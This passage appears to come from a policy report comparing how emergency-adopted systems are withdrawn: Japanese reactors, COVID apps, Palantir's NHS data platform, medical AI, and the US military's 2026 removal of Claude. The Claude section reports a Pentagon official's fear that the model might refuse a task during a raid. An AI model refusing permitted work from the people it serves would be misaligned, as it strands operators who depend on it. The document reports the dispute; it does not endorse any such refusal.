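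The shutdown probably also caused deaths. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, which led people to use less electricity and increased deaths in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of the population. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the government's energy-saving campaigns increased deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning.

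Neidell and colleagues conclude that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did. That is a strong argument for counting the harm a shutdown causes, but it does not settle whether Japan should have kept its reactors on. The benefit of the shutdown was the chance of preventing a second accident, which cannot be measured by the deaths from the first. Officials in 2011 also did not know which other plants had similar weaknesses. A narrower criticism is that they could have inspected and restarted the safest reactors sooner.

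Many of Japan's reactor shutdowns after the Fukushima accident were temporary in practice. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted, and owners had permanently retired about 20, including the six at Fukushima Daiichi.

### What differed

| Case | Who could prolong operation | Closing date | Substitutes | Cause of the emergency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Energy secretary alone | Agreed by owner and state; each order lasts 90 days | New gas plant and other sources; adequacy disputed | Forecast shortage | Still open more than 17 months after the planned date |
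| Germany | Parliament | In statute | Coal, imports and new gas supplies | War and gas cuts | Closed three and a half months late |
| Diablo Canyon | State legislature, with federal licensing | Set by agreement, then moved by statute | Incomplete in 2022 | Heatwaves and feared shortages | Five-year extension |
| Japan | Owners, with local consent and later a regulator's approval | None | Imported fuel and lower demand, at high cost | Reactor accident | All off by May 2012; some restarted later |

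A closing date in statute is clearly not enough, since Germany and California both changed the law under pressure. Their extensions differed in length by years. Germany's second date probably held because of a combination of a short extension, a ban on new fuel, a coalition partner that opposed further delay, and substitutes that arrived in time. With so few cases, there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

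Requiring several people to agree seems to favour whatever will happen if they don't. This requirement helped Germany's reactors to close and kept Japan's from restarting. In Michigan, the planned closure needed years of approvals, but one official could postpone it.

The availability of substitute power influenced these decisions less than one might expect. Japan shut its reactors despite having poor substitutes, and paid heavily, while Michigan's plant stayed open even though its owner and grid operator had planned for its absence. The cause of the emergency may explain more of the difference. After Fukushima, many Japanese voters saw the reactors as the danger, whereas the American and Californian officials worried about losing power. Germany complicates this explanation, because fear of nuclear accidents had shaped its original decision to close its reactors, but an outside emergency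 only delayed the closures.

### Where software differs

Wright's point about restarting a closed plant applies less well to most AI models. A grid operator with its own copy of a scheduling model can store it cheaply and reload it a month later, so trying to do without it is less risky than closing a coal plant. If a supplier hosts the model, the operator would need the supplier to keep it available.

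The engineers who can schedule by hand are more like Campbell than the AI tool is. Scheduling by hand is the older method, the engineers look expensive in a year without an emergency, and replacing them after they leave could take longer than an emergency allows. An official worried about an irreversible loss would have more reason to pay to keep those engineers than to forbid removing the AI tool.

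Substitutes for a power plant are also easier to judge than substitutes for an AI system. MISO can add up the capacity of the remaining plants and compare it with expected demand, yet people still disagree about Campbell. A grid operator has no similar calculation to show whether six engineers could replace an AI tool during an ice storm, so it would have to find out by trying.

An emergency order to keep an AI tool running would need to specify who maintains it and which version must stay available. Eddystone's owner had put off maintenance because it expected to close the plant, and a supplier about to retire a model would likewise have little reason to keep fixing its security flaws.

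All the American plants had a planned closing date, so an official had to issue a public order to keep them open, and opponents could challenge that order in court. Organisations rarely set a shutdown date for an AI system. If there is no date, the system can stay in use through an emergency and for years afterwards without anyone having to authorise it.

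## Digital systems adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governments and hospitals adopted software within weeks that they would normally have spent years buying and testing. Most of these systems were not AI, although one was a model that predicted which patients would get worse. Organisations later had to decide whether to keep the systems. Much of the software has since gone, but some has become part of ordinary public services.

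### Contact-tracing apps that closed

A contact-tracing app warns people who have been near someone with the virus. Phones running the app exchange random codes over a short-range radio link. In a decentralised design, each phone stores the codes it receives. When a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, the system publishes that user's codes and every other phone checks them against its stored codes, so no central office learns who met whom. In a centralised design, the codes received by the infected user's phone go to a government server, and officials can identify the contacts.

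People downloaded Germany's Corona-Warn-App more than 48 million times, according to the German government's *Corona-Warn-App to go into hibernation mode*. The app stopped issuing warnings at the end of April 2023 and was removed from app stores on 1 June. The government said this was because immunity had risen and infections were stable. Users could keep the app on their phones, along with their vaccination certificates and diary entries. Because the app was decentralised, the government had no central record of contacts to delete or reuse, but this also made the app hard to evaluate. The Local's *Germany's Corona warning app stops giving alerts after three years* (2023) reported that it had cost €220 million and that nobody could say exactly how many people had actively used it.

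The app's contracts gave the government regular occasions to reconsider it. Ministers told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the first contracts with the software companies SAP and T-Systems ran until May 2021, and that they would then review whether the country still needed the app. Running it cost about €3.94 million a month in 2021, according to a later answer to the Bundestag. The last contracts ended on 31 May 2023, according to the German news report *Corona-Warn-App im „Schlafmodus“*, so developing the app further would have required new ones. After the app had closed, the opposition Christian Democrats asked in the Bundestag's *Bilanz der Corona-Warn-App des Bundes* (2023) whether ministers had considered turning it into a vaccination record, a general warning app or a patient file.

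The NHS COVID-19 app, for England and Wales, closed on 27 April 2023. The health service had first tried a centralised app on the Isle of Wight, then abandoned it in June 2020 for a decentralised system from Apple and Google. Users could erase their contact records by deleting the app. In October 2020 the health department agreed to tell police forces whether contact tracers had ordered a particular person to isolate, but the agreement did not cover the app, because its users were anonymous.

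Michelle Kendall and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the NHS COVID-19 app had prevented about a million infections and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Its later closure was not due to failure, but it relied on people taking tests and reporting the results, and England had ended free testing for most people a year earlier.

Australia shut down COVIDSafe, its centralised contact-tracing app, in August 2022. The health minister, Mark Butler, said that it had cost A$21 million and had found only two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed. A law passed in May 2020 made it a crime to use the app's data for unrelated purposes, punishable by up to five years in prison. It also required the minister to end the scheme once the app was no longer needed or effective, after which officials had to delete the central data. The law did not cover the separate apps that Australian states used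 to record visits to shops and restaurants. Police in Western Australia obtained some of those records for a murder investigation, and the state did not ban the practice until June 2021.

Swiss law also required the government to shut down its app once it was no longer needed for the pandemic response. The government suspended the app in spring 2022 and ended it permanently in September 2023, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health (*SwissCovid app*). Ireland had a looser commitment. Its health service told The Journal, an Irish news site, that it would close its own app once the government deemed the crisis over, but had set no date.

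Decentralised storage removed the most tempting reason to keep these apps, which was a government database of who had met whom. Short contracts and legal duties to close the apps probably helped too. But the apps were also easy to give up, because by 2023 hardly any public service depended on them and nobody had to relearn how to work without them. The comparison therefore cannot show that good design would have been enough to get the apps closed if millions of people had still needed their warnings.

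### Singapore and China

Singapore's government initially said it would use data from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. Phones stored the records as codes, but the government held the key that could link the codes to people. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data under ordinary criminal procedure law, and it emerged that they had already done so in a murder case. By then, nearly 80 percent of residents had joined. The next month, parliament passed a law that let the police use the data only for seven categories of serious crime.

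Singapore's government retired TraceTogether in early 2023, although it had broken its original promise about the data. It said it had deleted the identifiable data except for records from a murder case, which it would keep indefinitely.

Starting in February 2020, local governments in China used health codes to rate each person green, yellow or red, and people needed a green code to enter many buildings or take a train. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red. Many of them had been trying to recover frozen savings, and some had planned to protest. The city later disciplined five officials.

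China dropped most of its COVID rules in December 2022, and local governments then handled their COVID systems differently. Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion pieces of personal data. Shanghai kept its health code and expanded its use to public transport and hospital visits. Residents may find the code more useful now than in 2020, but the infrastructure for checking people at entrances remains in place.

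### From a £1 contract to the Federated Data Platform

In March 2020 the NHS in England set up the COVID-19 Data Store to combine information on infections, hospital beds and equipment. According to NHS England's *The NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, creating such a store would normally have taken years. Palantir, an American data company that also makes the US military's Maven system, supplied its Foundry software for £1. An official blog post, *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), promised that "we will close the Covid-19 datastore" once the outbreak was contained, and that the companies involved would destroy the data or return it to the NHS. The promise included no date, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) noted that officials had still not proposed one a year later.

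| Period | Value | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 2020 | £1 | Almost nothing |
| Four months from mid-2020 | £1 million | £0.25 million |
| December 2020 to December 2022 | £23.5 million | £1.0 million |
| December 2022 to June 2023 | £11.5 million | £1.9 million |
| June 2023 to June 2024 | £24.9 million | £2.1 million |
| Federated Data Platform, first term to early 2027 | £182.2 million | £4.7 million |

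The contracts before the Federated Data Platform came to about £61 million. The work grew, and the last contract pays a group of companies led by Palantir to serve up to 240 NHS organisations, so the monthly figures are not prices for the same work.

NHS England's reasons for staying with Palantir changed after 2020. Its notice for the six-month extension, *Contract Extension of the Data Platform Services* (2023), called a change of contractor "both impractical and uneconomic" because the NHS would have to run two purchases of the same service at once. The extension agreement added that nobody else could provide the underlying software. A minister confirmed, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the NHS had considered no other supplier for the extension. Digital Health's *Palantir gets £11.5m six-month NHS contract extension* (2023) calculated that the price had apparently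 doubled.

These are switching costs like those in the 30-month example, and they were at least partly avoidable. NHS England had known since December 2020 when the two-year contract was due to end, but it didn't open the competition for a successor until January 2023, a month after that date.

The next contract was meant to ease a move away from Foundry. Its notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's contracts website, described a "smooth transition and exit service" for products developed during the pandemic. But Palantir's group then won the contract, worth up to £330 million over seven years, for a larger replacement system. An NHS England board paper recorded plans to move the existing products onto the new platform.

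Critics think that the emergency contract gave Palantir an unfair start. The news site openDemocracy argued in *Controversial ‘spy tech’ firm Palantir lands £23m NHS data deal* (December 2020) that the government had broken its assurances. openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove sued over the deal, and said that the government had conceded it would consult the public before expanding Palantir's role. NHS England denied conceding anything and told Digital Health that the claim was "completely spurious" (*Palantir’s contract ‘won’t be extended without public consultation’*, 2021). Digital Health's *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023) reported a widespread view that Palantir had a clear advantage in the later competition for that contract. NHS England replies in its *Contract explainer* that the tender was open and that several assessors judged the bids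 against published criteria. Palantir may have won because it already ran the system, because its software was better, or both.

### The decision not to leave in 2027

The Federated Data Platform connects records that hospitals hold in separate systems, so that staff can manage waiting lists, operating theatres and discharges. NHS England committed to an initial three-year contract with Palantir, ending in March 2027, with options to extend it by two years and then twice by one year. MPs pointed out in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Federated Data Platform* (2026), the record of a hearing in June, that the contract would end in March 2027 unless ministers chose to extend it, although people often call that date a "break clause". Officials had to tell Palantir by December 2026 if they wanted to leave.

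The contract includes several protections against lock-in. Although Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, NHS England owns the material it commissions, including a common format for describing NHS data, and can export its data at any time. Patient records stay in the hospitals' own systems, and NHS staff maintain many of the national products. The Imperial College team evaluating the platform for NHS England will not deliver its final report until 2029.

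At the hearing, ministers and officials defended the platform as useful and widely adopted. It was live in 139 hospital trusts, and the minister, Preet Kaur Gill, said it had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures. Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief digital officer, said moving to another supplier could take one to three years, and the NHS would have to stop developing the platform while the new one caught up. Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's data director, said the previous purchase had taken more than 15 months.

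Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the same committee that nobody yet knew how much the platform had helped, because nobody had properly estimated what would have happened without it. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for Greater Manchester's health board, agreed with the committee's chair that organisations with little technology beforehand were now at the greatest risk of lock-in. Those organisations also benefit most from the platform. Greater Manchester's health board had built its own system and could decline to use the platform, but a hospital that had relied on spreadsheets would have to go back to them if it stopped using the platform.

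In *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, Bartlett objects that Manchester's system is a regional analysis tool and cannot replace the software that hospitals use to run their wards. Hennessy had drawn a similar distinction at the hearing. Manchester is therefore good evidence that a health board can manage without the platform, but weaker evidence that a hospital can.

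Two parliamentary committees recommended that the government let Palantir's NHS contract end (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). In a July letter, the health committee called for an alternative by the spring, in the "interest of public confidence" (Morning Star, *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir*). In November the *Financial Times* reported that a government review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Writing for Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) argued in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* that this finding missed the point, because the contract obliges Palantir to support the NHS for up to 24 months after it ends.

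On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the government would extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years and end it in 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and did not say whether Palantir could bid for the next contract. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS". Foxglove welcomed the prospect of the contract ending but objected to two more years of payments, in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026).

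Foxglove's point about the 24 months is strong. If the contract had ended in March 2027 and Palantir had provided the full 24 months of support, hospitals would have been supported until March 2029, when the two-year extension also runs out. Ministers could therefore have committed to leaving without cutting off any hospital in 2027. The extension has the benefit of letting the NHS keep developing the platform in the meantime, but it leaves the exit to a later government.

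The timetable is also tight. Frith expects the next purchase to begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. If it starts in July, the NHS will choose a supplier in about January 2029, leaving less than three months to move every hospital. If it starts in December, the NHS will choose one after the extension has run out. Either way, the NHS will probably need Palantir's transition support or one of the remaining one-year options.

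### A contract that did end

Another British department stopped using a Palantir system it had adopted in an emergency. In 2022 the company built a system for free to match Ukrainian refugees with British hosts, then received two contracts worth £10 million, according to an official audit reported by Tech Monitor. According to MHCLG Digital's *From emergency to sustainability* (2026), the housing ministry began building its own replacement in the summer of 2024. It moved three years of data in stages, trained local councils and left its supplier in September 2025. The ministry says it is saving millions of pounds a year.

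The refugee system was far smaller than the NHS platform, and nobody used it to run operating theatres. But the ministry also built a replacement before the old contract ended, which the NHS has not yet done. This made the free emergency system much less permanent than its early history suggested.

### A prediction model for COVID-19 patients

The Epic Deterioration Index is an AI model that estimates how likely a hospital patient is to get worse. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using vital signs, test results and nurses' assessments. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed the model using data from patients treated before the pandemic. In April 2020, Casey Ross reported in the medical news site *STAT* that dozens of hospitals were using it for COVID-19 patients before anyone had shown that it worked for these patients.

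The hospitals' decision to use the model was understandable, because doctors were facing an unfamiliar disease and might soon have had to ration intensive care beds. The model was already in the records software, so turning it on was much easier than buying something new.

Karandeep Singh and colleagues published one of the first independent tests of the model in 2021, using 392 hospital stays for COVID-19 at the University of Michigan. About a quarter of the patients died, needed a ventilator or went into intensive care. The model scored a patient who deteriorated in this way higher than one who did not 79 percent of the time. At a high alert threshold, 74 percent of the patients it flagged did deteriorate, but it flagged only 39 percent of those who would, so hospitals could not assume that a patient without an alert was safe.

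Hospitals did not generally drop the model in response to these results. At Stanford's hospital, Robert Gallo and colleagues studied a programme from 2021 and 2022 in which a high score prompted nurses and doctors to discuss the patient. Patients just above the alert threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to seriously deteriorate than patients just below it. The estimate was imprecise, and the benefit may have come from the discussion as much as from the model, but the hospital had a good reason to continue.

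Dana Edelson and colleagues reported less favourable results in 2024. They compared six warning scores on more than 360,000 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system, and Epic's model did slightly worse than NEWS, a simple score that a nurse can add up by hand. Edelson has a financial interest in the top-ranked score, though that does not affect the comparison between Epic's model and NEWS. A hospital that wanted to stop using Epic's model could therefore fall back on NEWS. American hospitals do not have to publish which prediction models they use, so there is no reliable count of how many have stopped using Epic's.

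### The FDA's plan for ending emergency permissions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its rules in two ways during the pandemic. It issued emergency use authorisations, which let companies sell particular tests, ventilators and other devices without the usual approval. It also said it would not enforce some requirements for whole categories of products, including certain software for treating psychiatric conditions. In March 2023 it published a plan for ending each kind of permission.

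Manufacturers that relied on relaxed enforcement had 180 days after the public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023.

| Phase | Start | What manufacturers had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 May 2023 | Resume reports of injuries and malfunctions |
| 2 | 9 August 2023 | Register their products and report recalls and corrections |
| 3 | 7 November 2023 | Meet all the normal rules |

To keep selling its product, a manufacturer had to apply for normal approval, and the FDA had to accept the application for review before phase 3. The manufacturer could then continue selling while the FDA decided. The FDA also asked applicants how they would handle devices already in use if their application was rejected, including how they would notify patients and hospitals. Manufacturers therefore had to write something unusually close to a decommissioning plan before they knew whether they would need it.

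Emergency use authorisations did not end with the public health emergency, because they rest on separate declarations by the health secretary. The FDA promised to give 180 days' notice before those declarations ended. As late as 2025, the health department had not started that notice period, so manufacturers could continue to rely on their emergency authorisations.

The FDA could end emergency authorisations when it wanted to. In June 2021 it revoked those for imported respirators that lacked American approval and for systems that cleaned used respirators, because American factories were by then making enough approved ones. Other products moved to normal approval. CLEW Medical's AI tool for predicting when intensive care patients will deteriorate received an emergency authorisation in June 2020 and ordinary clearance in February 2021.

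The enforcement deadline also seems to have pushed at least one software company to apply for normal clearance. Akili released EndeavorOTC, a video game for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, in June 2023. The company relied on the pandemic policy even though the public health emergency had ended the month before. It then applied for clearance and received it in June 2024. The plan worked as intended in this case, but the product reached patients a year before the FDA finished reviewing it.

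### What separated the systems that stayed

These cases are well known largely because of how they ended, and several appear here for that reason. Readers therefore cannot use them to estimate what share of pandemic systems governments and hospitals kept. Thousands of dashboards, booking sites and spreadsheets probably disappeared without news coverage, and others may still be running unnoticed.

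| System | End date | Owner | Other uses found | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corona-Warn-App | Set by contracts | German government | Vaccination certificates | Low |
| NHS COVID-19 app | None fixed at launch | UK government | Few | Low |
| COVIDSafe | Law required closure when no longer needed | Australian government | Banned by law | Very low |
| TraceTogether | None fixed at launch | Singapore's government | Criminal investigations | Low by 2023 |
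| Chinese health codes | None nationally | Local governments | Blocking protesters; city services | Varied |
| NHS data store and its successor | "After the outbreak", then repeated contract dates | NHS owns the data, Palantir the software | Waiting lists and hospital planning | High |
| Epic Deterioration Index | None | Epic | Patients without COVID-19 | Probably low |
| FDA emergency permissions | 180 days after a trigger | Manufacturers, with FDA permission | Normal sales | An approval application, or lost sales |

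End dates alone had little effect on whether a system stayed in use. Palantir's contracts had clear end dates, but the NHS replaced each contract with another. The NHS COVID-19 app closed even though it had no fixed end date. The FDA's deadline had more force because manufacturers who missed it could not legally keep selling their products, and because manufacturers, rather than officials, had to act to keep those products on the market.

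Private ownership does not explain the pattern either. Germany paid SAP and T-Systems millions of euros a month for the Corona-Warn-App, so both companies had a reason to defend it, yet the app closed on schedule. Higgs's iron triangles would predict more resistance.

The clearest difference between the systems is whether people found a use for them that would outlast the pandemic. An app that warned people about infections was of little use once they stopped reporting tests. But the NHS still had long waiting lists, and Epic's model could score any hospital patient. A lasting use can be a good reason to keep a system, but it also lets crisis dependence keep growing after the emergency ends.

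## A wartime case: removing Claude from the US military in 2026

In 2026 the US government removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its armed forces while they were using it to fight a war. The removal took about seven months. It is perhaps the most direct test so far of whether an organisation can withdraw a critical AI system during an emergency, but the military replaced Claude with other companies' models and kept the work automated throughout.

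### How the military came to rely on one model

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir hosted the model on those networks. The military also used other frontier models on unclassified systems, but until early 2026 Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified ones.

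The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

Claude also became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. A source told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and pick out patterns. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

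Developers had also built many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. Palantir would therefore have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model.

Senior officials seem to have noticed this dependence only in January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. The company has described the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a warning. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael imagined the software refusing a task during the next raid. Michael went to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised they had no alternative supplier.

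### The dispute over two limits

Anthropic had never allowed the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in its contracts. The company could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

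The Pentagon argued that the military should decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Officials also thought the limits were unnecessary, because mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and the department's own policies restricted autonomous weapons. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael said. He also described a practical danger, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit.

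Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company was also concerned that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

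The two sides therefore agreed on most uses of Claude. They disagreed about whether current law limited the other two uses enough, and about who should decide if it did not.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He was therefore threatening to force the company to supply a system that he was also prepared to drop as a danger.

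### The ban and the start of the war

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for agencies "like the Department of War", his administration's name for the Defense Department. *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (Ma, 2026) attributes the longer period to Claude's unusual position on classified systems. Trump also threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out, so the government was demanding continued supply of a system it had ordered removed.

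The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Two sources confirmed that the US military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. This use did not break the president's order, because the phase-out had just begun. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. The military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

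Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked access at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An orderly withdrawal would have started with that step. The court record shows how quickly these agencies cut access but contains little about what they lost, so it is weak evidence that they could leave without much disruption.

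### The memo of 6 March

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued instructions for carrying out the ban in a memo dated 6 March (the California court dates it 5 March). According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Davies gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks. Contractors had to stop using them on defence work by the same deadline.

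Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risks. The memo reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper to expect "a flurry of waiver requests". There is no public count of the exemptions Davies granted.

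As with the M-25-21 waiver for civilian agencies, a unit could qualify because it had neglected its fallback. But Davies made the final decision herself and worked for a defence secretary who wanted Claude removed, so units probably could not count on her approval.

Davies also told officials to give priority to removing Claude from systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. An orderly withdrawal would normally begin where a mistake would do the least damage. Starting with nuclear systems makes sense if the model is dangerous, which was the department's official position. But if the model was sound and the dispute was about contract terms, starting there exposed the most important systems to the risks of a changeover first.

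### A deadline that moved twice

The final date moved by 33 days in all. Most of the dates below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Instruction | Issued | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |
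| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | 9 July | Under eight weeks | 1 September |

The first change was small, because Davies restarted the 180 days when she wrote her memo. The second added 27 days, and the war may not have been the reason. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing one of Anthropic's two lawsuits in California, temporarily blocked the ban and one version of the supply chain designation. Lin (2026) delayed the order's effect until 2 April and left the department free to move to other AI suppliers for lawful reasons. Davies's second memo, also dated 2 April, was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an "unacceptable supply chain risk". The department may therefore have reissued the instruction in order to comply with the court, and restarted the 180 days by doing so.

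A Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), instead says the department missed its original target because so many of its systems contained Claude. Both explanations could be true, since officials struggling to meet the first deadline would have welcomed a reason to reset it.

The order also took a long time to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May. The laboratory's notice followed seven weeks later, although some of its contractors had apparently heard earlier. The notice set a date four weeks before the department's deadline to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

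### Reluctant staff and hidden dependence

Many of the people who had to remove Claude did not want to. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters they considered it better than the alternatives, and one contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows, so Claude was becoming harder to replace even after the order to remove it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

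Most of these sources were anonymous, and people who dislike an order may exaggerate the harm it does. But they also described specific losses. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to sort data. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Contractors also had trouble finding out where they used Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a firm could depend on Anthropic through a subcontractor without knowing it. Turner pointed out that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Trade associations told the California court that the ban had thrown members' workflows "into disarray". Contractors had to decide whether to switch completely to another supplier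 or to leave in a way that would let them return quickly if the Pentagon reinstated Anthropic.

Forecasts of how long the change would take varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", which the magazine described as a matter of minutes on a classified network. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. The estimates differ because loading a new model is quick, while testing and approving everything that people have built around the old one is slow. The department reported finishing in about seven months, so it seems that either Saunders's estimate was too high for most of its systems or officials approved the replacements unusually fast.

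Staff also had to learn the new models' faults. Kahn told Scientific American that people who had used Claude for months knew which answers to double-check, and might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, to be slightly higher early in the switch, which the military was making during a war.

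### Did the change affect operations?

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 percent of its work off Claude and would finish by the end of the month. He was discussing classified systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He did not explain what he had counted, and moving 90 percent of users, for instance, would be different from moving 90 percent of systems.

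He also said that Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago". This fits poorly with some other accounts, though they are compatible if Palantir switched in late spring or early summer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's digital and AI office, estimated in mid-March that even starting to move away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran would take over a month. Reuters' sources expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. In October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) still gave Maven as the main example of a system that had needed to change models. Neither Palantir nor the department seems to have published a date for the switch.

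In the same report, on 5 October, the BBC said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The report came six days after the revised deadline and less than six weeks after the original one. It is unclear whether the National Security Agency had also stopped. The agency is part of the Defense Department and had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the rest of the department was removing Claude.

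A week later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the military now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar has an interest in saying this, because Palantir sells Maven and he credited the ability to switch models with driving the company's commercial growth.

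Michael was also enthusiastic, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He may be right, since by September they were comparing newer models with one that the department had been trying to remove since March. But neither he nor Sankar offered any measurements to show that the change went smoothly, such as error rates or the time analysts needed for the same task before and after it. The reports of staff returning to Excel suggest at least some disruption, though perhaps not in the units doing the fighting.

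### The courts and the "active military conflict"

Hegseth had based the supply chain designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The challenge under the first law went to Lin in California. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the second law allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.

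In her March order, Lin distinguished dropping Claude from punishing Anthropic. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called her decision "a disgrace".

Two weeks later, on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the other designation until the court had decided whether it was lawful. In their order, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the judges acknowledged that the case raised difficult questions and that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They weighed this harm, which they described as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained vital AI "during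 an active military conflict". They thought a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted.

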